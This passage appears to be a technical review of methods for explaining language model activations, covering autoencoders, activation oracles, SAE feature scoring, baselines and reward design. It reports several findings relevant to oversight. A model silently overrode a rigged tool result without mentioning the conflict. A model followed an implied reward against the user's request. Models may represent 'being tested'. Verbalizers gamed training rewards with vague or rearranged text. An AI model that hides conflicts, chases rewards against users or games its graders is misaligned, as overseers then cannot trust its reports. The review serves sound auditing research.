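The developers of NLAs don't treat accurate reconstruction as proof that an explanation is true. In its announcement, Anthropic defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction, but warns that explanations can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations for themes and give more weight to claims that recur. They compared explanations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true.

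The researchers also used other methods to check their main findings. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance. In a separate analysis of which features influenced the output, the researchers found that features for "ends with 91" were active before the tool returned anything and outweighed the tool's result.

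In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

Their most direct test was to edit an explanation and see whether the model's behavior changed as the edit predicted. After the first line of the couplet about the carrot, the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, along with related words such as "carrot". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", although this worked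 cleanly only about half the time.

This is compatible with the finding that an edit barely affects reconstruction error. The rabbit edit changed many words, and the researchers enlarged the difference before adding it. Also, the direction in which an edit moves the reconstruction can contain useful information even when the edit barely changes the reconstruction's distance from the activation. Steering uses that direction, which the reconstruction score doesn't measure.

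A second steering experiment is better evidence about what the model represents, because the edited word didn't appear in the output. The system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered with a random vector. But the behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

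Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal connection, but they question what the added vector acts on. It might change a belief about rewards, or it might work like an extra instruction that even numbers are bad. They also point out that checks are hardest to find for the claims that matter most. For example, references to being tested appear in the explanations more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers make the tests more realistic. A state that represented only how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way.

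The proposed remedy builds on the developers' own method. A researcher would edit a characterizing clause and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for the clause, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behavior with what the clause predicts.

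## What an explanation adds to what the reader already has

An explanation can be true, specific and distinct from its rivals, and still tell readers nothing that they couldn't have found out without it. Its informativeness is therefore relative to a baseline:

gain = (score with the explanation) − (score of the baseline on the same test)

The gain over the base rate is the simplest case. Researchers also use stronger baselines, and each one rules out another way of getting a good score:

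| Baseline | What a gain over it rules out |
|---|---|
| Chance | Lucky guesses |
| A rule that ignores the explanation | Clues in the way the researcher built the test |
| A shuffled explanation | Help that any explanation from the same set would have given |
| A network with random weights | Patterns in text that even an untrained network passes on |
| A reader who has the original text | Content that the reader could have worked out from the text |

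The order is approximate, since a good rule can score higher than a reader given a shuffled explanation. The last baseline matters mainly for explanations of single activations, because a reader testing an explanation of a feature already has the text.

### A rule that never reads the explanation

Neuronpedia stores the results of many fuzzing tests, in which a reader judges whether the marks in a text are on the right tokens. For *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen examined 1,001 of them, covering 500 random features of the small model GPT-2. Each test has 20 snippets on which the feature fires and five on which it doesn't, and the snippets give away the answers in two ways:

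- **Position.** The software cuts each firing snippet to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation. The peak is therefore usually on the ninth token, which gets a mark. In the silent snippets, a random sampler chooses where the marks go, but it restarts from the same seed each time. It picks the same positions over and over, and these almost never include the ninth.
- **Number.** The silent snippets have 3.6 marks on average, and the firing ones have 1.9.

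Because of the position clue, a rule that only checks whether the ninth token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979. A rule that only counts the marks reaches 0.969, and language models that read the explanations reach 0.838.

The current version of EleutherAI's pipeline has a similar flaw. It always marks the same position in silent texts, but marks that position in only 4.3% of firing texts. Answering "yes" when the position is unmarked and "no" otherwise is correct for all the silent texts and 95.7% of the firing ones, a balanced accuracy of about 0.978.

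Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the positions of the marks from the software's code. If the marks in the silent snippets were in truly random positions, the ninth-token rule would score only 0.880, and its lead over the language models would be much less certain. The counting rule doesn't depend on those positions.

The order of texts in a simulation test can also reveal which ones activate the neuron most strongly. OpenAI's published test sets list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. Predicting activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts, so it couldn't have used this shortcut.

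Readers don't necessarily use a shortcut just because it exists. On Neuronpedia's first 50 features, the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer for 16 of the snippets shown to each of three language models. The models answered 14, 14 and 15 of these correctly. They may still have used the number of marks, since they tended to be more accurate on features where counting worked well. But a score of 0.838 isn't evidence for an explanation by itself if a rule that ignores the explanation scores higher.

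Chen then built a test without the position clue, using ordinary web text cut into 64-token windows with the peak at a random position. Each of 49 features had about five such windows and five random ones. The task was simulation, so there were no marks to count. The reader was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text. Its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 on average with the real explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one. The best rule that predicted a peak at the same position in every window scored 0.015. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

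Jev had scored 0.478 for the same features on Neuronpedia's snippets. But always predicting a peak on the ninth token scored above 0.7 on those snippets, so the lower score of 0.331 is better evidence that the explanations helped. The features ranked similarly on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The leak makes the level of the old scores hard to interpret, but there is no evidence that it changed which explanations scored best.

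Fuzzing needs a different fix, which is to give the marks in silent texts the same distribution as those in firing texts. Any rule that uses only the marks then has an expected balanced accuracy of 50%. Chen proved this but didn't build a test with matched marks.

### Shuffled and missing explanations

Scoring a rule that ignores the explanation shows how well a test can be answered without it. To check whether a particular reader used the explanations, they can be shuffled among the test items, which keeps the same style, length and mix of topics and changes only which explanation goes with which item.

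Researchers sometimes leave the explanation blank instead, which can produce a very different baseline. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's snippets to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on new features with the real explanations. The first two baseline scores below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Baseline | Score | Gain from the real explanation |
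|---|---|---|
| Same model, blank explanation | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Same model, shuffled explanation | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Model trained without any explanations | 0.44 | 0.09 |

Comparison with a blank explanation makes the real one look most valuable, because the model had never seen a blank during training and handled it badly. A model trained without explanations learned to use the clues in the snippets and got 83% of the full score. Comparison with that model is the fairest for a reader trained on the task, and it shows a gain of only 0.09. The REV score for rationales relies on the same kind of comparison. A general-purpose language model can't easily unlearn explanations, so a shuffled control is more practical there.

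A shuffled control can't detect every leak. For every feature that Chen processed with EleutherAI's pipeline, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test texts. An explanation that only described those 10 texts would score well on them, while an explanation of another feature would not. This would inflate the gap between real and shuffled explanations, and only testing on texts the explainer hasn't seen would correct it.

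### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Even an explanation that beats its shuffled control may describe something trivial. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by explaining the features of networks that had never learned anything. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

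- The ordinary trained model.
- Two versions in which random numbers replaced the weights, one of which kept the trained vectors for individual tokens.
- The model as it was before training began.
- A control in which every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE and then did the fuzzing test. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. Only the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smaller models, which fits Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found that the scores separated a trained one-layer network from a random one.

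The explanations of the random networks can be correct. A random network still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "stop". The explanation "the word stop" then predicts well when the feature fires, so it is informative about the feature even though the network has learned nothing about stopping.

Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires only on "stop" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay lower in the random ones. The trained models therefore had more complex features, but the fuzzing score didn't reflect this. The researchers recommend routinely comparing SAEs with random networks, but don't claim that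 SAE features are meaningless.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and instead fixed some parts of the SAE at random values, or let them move only a limited distance from random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of whether single features track known concepts, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

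The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the SAEs that matched ordinary ones on interpretability were trained under the loosest restriction. It requires each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so the direction can turn by up to 37°. That leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions. But the result still shows that a score near 0.9 isn't evidence of a fully learned set of features.

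Other measures do separate the cases. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched features of an image model to human-labeled concepts. The matching scores dropped sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations. This doesn't contradict the result for random transformers, which involved a different kind of randomness. But it does suggest that matching labels made independently of the features is harder than matching explanations written to fit them.

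### How the test's settings move the scores

An explanation's gain over the baseline is only meaningful if both are scored on the same test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* shows how much the scores change when the test changes. The researchers scored about 250 features per experiment, on SAEs for Pythia 160M and the larger Apertus 8B. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the explanations, and the wording of the explanations.

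They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If each feature got the same score every time, the ICC would be 1. If the differences between features were all noise, it would be about 0, and an estimate can come out slightly negative. These are the results for Pythia 160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
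|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. For most scores, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as often as expected by chance. Scores averaged over many features varied much less between draws. A researcher can therefore use these scores to describe a large set of features, but a single test is a poor way to choose the best-explained ones.

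Some of the instability may reflect real differences between the texts, since a feature that fires on legal text could have a good explanation and still score badly on computer code. That can't explain why scores also changed between two collections of general web text. A low ICC can also mean that the features hardly differ in quality, because the formula compares noise with the spread between features. In either case, a difference of a few points between two papers means little if they used different texts.

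Comparing a real explanation with a shuffled one on the same texts avoids much of this problem, since an easy sample tends to raise both scores. Another weakness of fuzzing is that its scores changed a lot when only the wording of an explanation changed, which should hardly matter if the reader is responding to the meaning.

### Does a verbalizer add anything to the text?

A verbalizer's explanation of a single activation needs a stronger baseline, because the researcher usually has the text that produced the activation. The verbalizer might reconstruct that text from the activation and comment on it as any reader could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion. Because a verbalizer is a capable language model, it might also answer from its own knowledge instead of extracting the studied model's knowledge from the activation.

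In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities. They call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Their main verbalizer was a forerunner of activation oracles. They began with questions from earlier studies, such as what currency is used in a country the text mentions.

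With Llama 3.1 8B, the verbalizer answered 64% of the questions correctly, and the same language model also got 64% when given only the text and no activations. With Ministral 8B, the verbalizer got 61% and the model given only the text got 68%. The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations. An ordinary copy of Llama that read only these imperfect reconstructions again averaged 64%. Correct answers to these questions therefore can't show that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the input.

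Next the researchers taught a model facts about invented people, which no verbalizer could know in advance. In the first version, the facts fitted stereotypes about the people's names, and the verbalizer got 72% of the home countries right. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it got 3% right, and its answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched what the model had learned. In a third version, with made-up names and facts, it got none right on any of six topics.

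The researchers also reversed the experiment by teaching the made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the model under study. The verbalizer's answers still matched those facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the topic. Each topic had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would explain some of the matches, but even a guess from the right list relied on the verbalizer's knowledge rather than the model's.

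The failure on made-up facts is harder to interpret. The model had learned them, but they might not have been in the activations the verbalizer received. In a later version of the experiment, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations got only 18% to 38% right. The experiments also used small models and an early verbalizer.

An explanation can also score well on reconstruction through text inversion, by repeating the source text. Bazzani and Mossing built a natural language autoencoder that received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. Its explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source text word for word, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens, with no explanation, accounted for 64% of the variance in the activations, compared with about 80% for the autoencoder.

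Other experiments have found content that wasn't in the text:

- The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues sometimes named a fine-tuned model's secret word. The word wasn't in the prompt, so text inversion can't explain these answers.
- *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same prompt to three copies of a model, each trained to hide a different word. One unchanged verbalizer described the three copies differently. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's own knowledge could have produced that difference, because both were the same each time.
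- *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combined the activations of three words from an analogy and checked whether the explanation named the fourth. The researchers also explained the third word's activation alone and set aside the analogies where that was enough to produce the answer. The explanations still named the fourth word in the remaining cases, although at later positions in the prompt this held only for the largest model.

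In the first two experiments, researchers had added the hidden content by fine-tuning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* explains why such cases are favorable. Under its definitions, someone who reads activations has an advantage over a transcript reader only for accounts that are in the activation but not in the input. A fine-tuned secret is a clear example, but it is less clear how much such content exists when a model behaves oddly in ordinary use.

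### Predicting what a model would have done

*Would this change your answer?* tested this on ordinary behavior. Its pipeline, CHIVE, looks for unexpected answers to mostly real user prompts, edits the prompts, and measures how often the behavior still occurs. For example, when asked to explain a function called randomNum, Gemma 3 27B wrongly gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, instead of 2 to 11, in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30, so the original names were causing the mistake.

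Each test item was a claim that a specific edit would substantially change how often a specific behavior occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also query an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or labeled SAE features up to five times. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

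| What Opus 4.8 had | AUC |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE features | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. Allowing more queries or showing more tokens made no significant difference, and the result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit from the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the autoencoder, falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

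The tools did affect Opus's answers. With the autoencoder, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on more than a tenth of the claims, mostly toward "the edit won't matter". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. In one case, Gemma had copied the channel name "xqc" from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The explanations mentioned famous streamers, one of whom uses that name, and Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

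The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. On their own, these clues predicted which claims were true better than chance, with an AUC of 0.60. Adding them to a prediction based on the transcript raised its AUC by only 0.001, so they gave almost no new information to someone who had read the transcript.

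The researchers applied the same baseline to the four case studies in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an autoencoder to find the cause of a behavior, including the case of the Russian answers to English prompts. They described each behavior to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked for five guesses. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts for every case and both models. This suggests that the autoencoder wasn't needed to come up with the ideas, though its evidence can still help support them.

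The test favors the transcript in that every correct answer came from editing a prompt, so readers could see all the causes in the text. In a commentary attached to *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the post that announced the study, one of the researchers argues that interpretability should help most where such experiments are impractical. For example, a model might avoid doing harm because it has realized, without saying so, that it is being tested. The study provides no direct evidence about these cases. But nobody can check the tools' answers in them, so the tools' failure on a checkable version is a bad sign.

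The post also points out that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, don't report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone. Adding this would take little effort, and without it nobody can tell how much evidence the tools contributed.

### The same explanation for a weaker and a stronger reader

Bazzani and Mossing found a case in which a model did better with explanations than with the text itself. They collected 849 English essays by writers with nine native languages, 996 prose excerpts from three historical periods, and 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups. After removing documents that gave away the answer, they asked Qwen3-8B to identify the writer's native language, the period or the author's age group. The model read either the document or an autoencoder's explanations of Qwen3-8B's own activations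 at four to eight random points in the document.

The researchers asked each question in 32 ways, and Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the explanations than with the text for almost every wording. They conclude that the model's activations contain knowledge that it can't or won't state when asked. This is plausible, because information about a writer's background helps a model predict the next word, while its training as an assistant does little to encourage such guesses in its answers.

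However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when it read the text alone, so the native language was often clear enough from the essay even though Qwen3-8B couldn't report it. The explanations were much less informative for Opus than for Qwen3-8B. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, they turned information already in the text into a form that a weaker reader could use. An explanation can therefore help a reader even if it contains nothing beyond the input, as long as it states something the reader would have missed.

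The experiment leaves some doubt about why the explanations helped. The autoencoder wrote eight explanations at each point, so Qwen3-8B had 32 to 64 of them per document. Having Qwen3-8B write the same number of notes on the text before answering would show whether the extra processing was enough to produce the gain. The autoencoder's training also began with summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, which may have taught it to mention such traits. Qwen3-8B got the explanations in place of the text, so the comparison doesn't measure what they add for a reader who also has the text.

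Bauer and colleagues found a similar advantage when they asked why Qwen3-8B was about to reconsider its reasoning. An oracle that received the last 50 activations scored higher than Qwen3-8B reading the full text. Here too, the model that read the text was small.

The choice of reader also affects what the CHIVE result means. All three models that used the tools were far more capable than the models they made predictions about, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B, which made the transcript a very strong baseline. Someone auditing the most capable model available has no stronger model to read its transcripts. A reader about as capable as the audited model would be a more realistic baseline for that audit, and explanations might add more for that reader.

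## What training against a score does to explanations

A weak score does more harm as a training reward than as a measurement. Suppose 5% of a verbalizer's explanations are vague, and the score gives each of these 1 when it deserves 0. The other explanations get 0.6, which they deserve. The verbalizer's average score is then 0.62 instead of 0.57, so a researcher who only measures the verbalizer overestimates it by 0.05.

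If the researcher trains the verbalizer on the same score, the error grows. The usual method samples several explanations of each activation and makes those with above-average scores more likely. A vague explanation scores above average whenever the group also contains less vague ones, so vague explanations become more common until the verbalizer writes little else. The average score approaches 1 while the fair score approaches 0. A penalty for drifting from the starting model can slow this or stop it partway, but the reward still favors vague explanations.

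### When it pays to be specific

Suppose an explainer can make either a specific claim, which it believes with probability *p*, or a vague claim that is certainly true. The specific claim earns *g* if it is right and costs *k* if it is wrong, and the vague claim earns *v*. The expected reward for being specific is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*k*. This is greater than *v* only if

*p* > (*k* + *v*) / (*k* + *g*)

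The table shows this threshold for five rewards, all with *g* = 1.

| Reward | *k* | *v* | Being specific pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost nothing, vague truths earn full marks | 0 | 1 | 1 (never) |
| Errors cost 9, vague truths earn nothing | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Errors cost 1, vague truths earn half marks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Errors cost 1, vague truths earn nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
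| Errors cost nothing, vague truths earn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 (always) |

The first reward is the game an explainer can win by saying nothing, and the last encourages guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most popular tests of language models also encourage guessing, because they give no credit for "I don't know" and don't penalize errors. It proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With *g* = 1 and *v* = 0, this makes the threshold exactly *t*. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies the same rule to systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. Its penalty of 4 makes answering worthwhile above 80% confidence.

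An explainer could avoid this all-or-nothing choice by attaching a probability to each claim, because a proper scoring rule would then reward it for stating its real confidence. Explanations rarely include probabilities, so the threshold matters in practice.

How much an explainer leaves out depends on how well it can distinguish its correct claims from its incorrect ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of its claims about a text's theme were correct, but only 24% of its claims about details were. If an explainer could judge its claims only by these averages, a threshold of 0.5 would lead it to write about themes and drop every detail, even though vague true claims added nothing to its score. If it could identify which details were probably correct, it could keep those.

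Resampling is an easy way to find out which answers are likely to be right. Bauer and colleagues had an activation oracle name the secret word that a model was hiding, and its answers were right 46.6% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per case and kept an answer only when at least eight samples agreed. This left answers for 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0, answering every time averages −0.07 per case, while answering only when at least eight samples agree averages 0.17.

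### Rewarding explanations for being true

Researchers first ran into this problem with ordinary long answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model rewarded only for the share of its claims that were true learned to give much shorter and less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well led to a different problem. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward has three parts:

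*F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μR*

Here *F* is the number of true claims, *T* is the total number of claims, and *R* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The constants *λ* and *μ* set the weights of detail and overall quality. Training with this reward reduced the share of false claims by 23.1 percentage points on average, and the answers contained 23% more true claims. A model can therefore become more accurate without becoming less detailed. But the reward relies on checking claims against web searches, which can't show what an activation represents.

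Bazzani and Mossing used a similar reward to train an NLA for Qwen3-8B, checking its claims against the text. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the text up to the activation, four possible continuations, and eight explanations of the activation, and it scored each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9. They added this score to the reconstruction reward, weighting it to account for about half of the variation in the total.

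Penalizing false claims throughout training reduced their number in the explanations, but apparently by making the text vaguer and more hedged. In one example, the source text announced a university's Korean-language event at which the winner would get Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA described a Berkeley student organization and a Korean club at Loyola in Chicago, neither of which appears in the text. The NLA trained with the penalty described an academic event, probably at a university, that involved Korean language or culture.

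The vague version is better for a reader because it is true and rules out most other texts, while the original would mislead the reader about the university. But the training removed the false names without supplying the right one. It would presumably also remove correct names in which the NLA had low confidence.

The rubric that Bazzani and Mossing published seems designed to prevent this, since it gives vague truths almost no credit and specific, correct claims a lot. However, they don't say whether the long run used this rubric, and they describe that run only as penalizing false claims. If the earlier reward gave specific truths no more credit than vague ones, *g* equaled *v* and being specific could not raise the expected score. If the long run did use the published rubric, the size of the penalty is probably the cause, because the rubric penalizes errors heavily. With *v* = 0 and *g*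 = 1, a penalty of 3 puts the threshold at 0.75, the same as giving half credit to vague truths with a penalty of 1.

Under the rubric, claims that the judge can't check, including those about the model's inner state, are supposed to neither raise nor lower the score. But the description of the lowest score includes explanations that are mostly uncheckable. Either way, the reward doesn't encourage the NLA to report what the model is thinking, which is what an auditor most wants to know.

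Bazzani and Mossing's solution was to add the factuality reward only at the end, for 50 iterations after 500 iterations of ordinary training. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and Opus's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The explanations became worse at mentioning concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activations, but the other evaluations showed no meaningful decline. This is a good practical result, although the rise in vagueness may be small mainly because the phase was short, with the extra reward at full strength for only 25 iterations.

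Opus 4.8 both gave the rewards and graded the accuracy of the final claims, so some of the improvement could come from learning what Opus accepts. Dingeto found a clear case of a reward rising without real improvement. He used two methods to train a verbalizer to make claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose both times, but a separate audit that altered the claims one at a time showed no improvement. The verbalizer had mostly merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

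### Changing the oracle's training questions

Training can also make explanations less vague without using a reward. Bauer and colleagues made their activation oracle more specific partly by training it on questions about what a model would write later in its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The oracle had to answer from activations in the first part, and it couldn't do well by just describing the topic.

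The researchers made three other changes:

- The oracle received activations from five neighboring layers instead of one.
- It practiced predicting nearby text on the model's own reasoning instead of on web pages.
- They doubled the strength with which they added the activations to the oracle's internal vectors.

A language model measured vagueness by judging whether the oracle's description of the reasoning was concrete, specific to the problem and falsifiable. This score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, mostly because of the new questions and the extra layers. The average over the whole benchmark, where 0 is again chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions alone brought it to 0.310.

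One of the other tests is harder to pass with a generic answer. The oracle receives activations for the same tokens in different contexts, and the test checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on this test too, which is better evidence that the new oracle uses what is in the activations than the vagueness score is.

They also tried to reward good answers directly, but this helped less than better training questions did. Training on pairs of better and worse answers was unstable and often made the oracle repeat much the same output. They then tried reinforcement learning with a rubric that covered, among other things, whether an answer was specific and falsifiable, and whether it changed when the oracle received activations from a different context. Some scores improved and others got worse. The researchers blame their unreliable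 judge, and they had limited time, so a reward might still work.

### Rewarding explanations that activate the feature

With features, researchers don't need a language model to decide whether an explanation is right, because they can measure the feature's activation. *SAEExplainer* describes an explainer trained in this way:

1. The explainer is a language model that takes a feature's direction as input. It first learns to imitate the default labels on Neuronpedia.
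2. It writes six candidate explanations for each of several thousand new features.
3. Another language model writes four short texts from each candidate.
4. The candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of the four texts.
5. Training makes the best candidate more likely and a lower-scoring candidate less likely. Where possible, the lower-scoring one is the best of those that scored at least 15% less, so that the choice is difficult.
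6. The researchers repeat steps 2 to 5 with the improved explainer.

Like other scores based on generated texts, this reward doesn't penalize an explanation for being too narrow. It also penalizes vague explanations less than averaging the four texts' activations would, because it uses only the highest activation. If a text about medicine has a 30% chance of activating the drug feature strongly, at least one of four will do so 76% of the time.

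The explanations did become more specific. On one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the texts written from them pushed the feature above half of its highest recorded activation, compared with 34% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 56% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the feature about the Dart programming language, a text written from the new explanation reached an activation of 135.5, compared with a recorded high of 80.6 on Neuronpedia. The explanation lists several of the language's objects and libraries, and the text used most of them in one sentence. An explanation can therefore receive a high reward for listing strong triggers, whether or not it describes the feature's usual inputs.

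The researchers also report the gap between the feature's average activation on texts meant to activate it and on texts meant not to. This is an evaluation, not the reward. These are the results for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

| Explanations | Texts meant to activate | Texts meant not to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 19.01 | 0.62 | 18.39 |
| GPT-5 | 26.22 | 0.55 | 25.67 |
| *SAEExplainer* | 28.72 | 0.47 | 28.25 |

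The gap is almost the same as the first column, because the instructions for the second set require sentences completely unrelated to the explanation, and such sentences hardly ever activate a rare feature. The gap is therefore a poor test of how sharply an explanation separates the feature from its neighbors.

A human evaluation used harder negatives. For each of 50 features, three people read an explanation and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. On average, they were right for 43.7 features with the new explanations, 40.7 with Claude's and 31 with the default labels. This is good evidence that the new explanations improve on the default labels the explainer started from, though their lead over Claude's is only three features. The activating texts were all strong examples, so the test wouldn't detect whether an explanation left out weaker ones.

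Some evidence suggests that the reward narrows explanations too much. When the explainer wrote ten candidates per feature instead of two, so that the reward was used to select from more options, its explanations became better at producing activating texts but worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output. The researchers conclude that maximizing activation makes explanations lose some of their broader meaning.

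### What reconstruction training removes

An NLA's reconstruction reward doesn't depend on truth, so an empty statement is rewarded only if it helps rebuild the activation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* discusses a 2026 study in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested what happens to a statement that can't help. They added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to all of the Claude-written summaries that an NLA first learns to imitate. The verbalizer, trained on Qwen2.5-7B, learned to end every explanation with it.

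Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of its 780 iterations. A sentence that appears in every explanation carries no information about which activation the verbalizer received, so the reconstructor can't use it. It also uses up some of the 150 tokens each explanation is allowed. Zhang and Turner think the verbalizer got a higher reward by using those tokens for words that vary with the activation. Without the limit, the sentence might have lasted much longer.

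They also had Claude use metaphors to express a love of Carthage in the summaries, which should be harder to remove. Carthage appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 explanations in 1,000 still mentioned Carthage, but none expressed affection for it.

These results support the expectation that reconstruction training limits Barnum descriptions, but the same training can also remove useful content. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their evaluations improved during the first 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. After that, explanations became worse at naming the technique behind a math answer and at revealing when a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training may replace details that help an auditor with details that help the reconstructor more.

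False statements can persist through training because they can vary with the activation. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to make every statement in the starting summaries false. After training, the NLA that started from these summaries explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for an ordinary one. Opus 4.8 judged only 0.7% of its claims to be true of the text. For the ordinary NLA, that share fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

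Some of the reconstruction may come from the few true parts. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token still explained 67% of the variance. False wording can also work as a code. When Dingeto trained small NLAs on template texts whose content he knew exactly, the reconstruction depended on some false wording in all five runs with standard training. That dependence mostly disappeared when he used a reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer, but the dependence on true claims remained.

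*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* reports the same mix of improvement and decline in NLAs for three open models. As training went on, the explanations became more useful for telling similar texts apart, but they also contained more unsupported claims, contradictions and filler. One text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave three different names, all wrong. A reader could still learn that the text was about somebody's real name, and the reconstructor could presumably use that information too.

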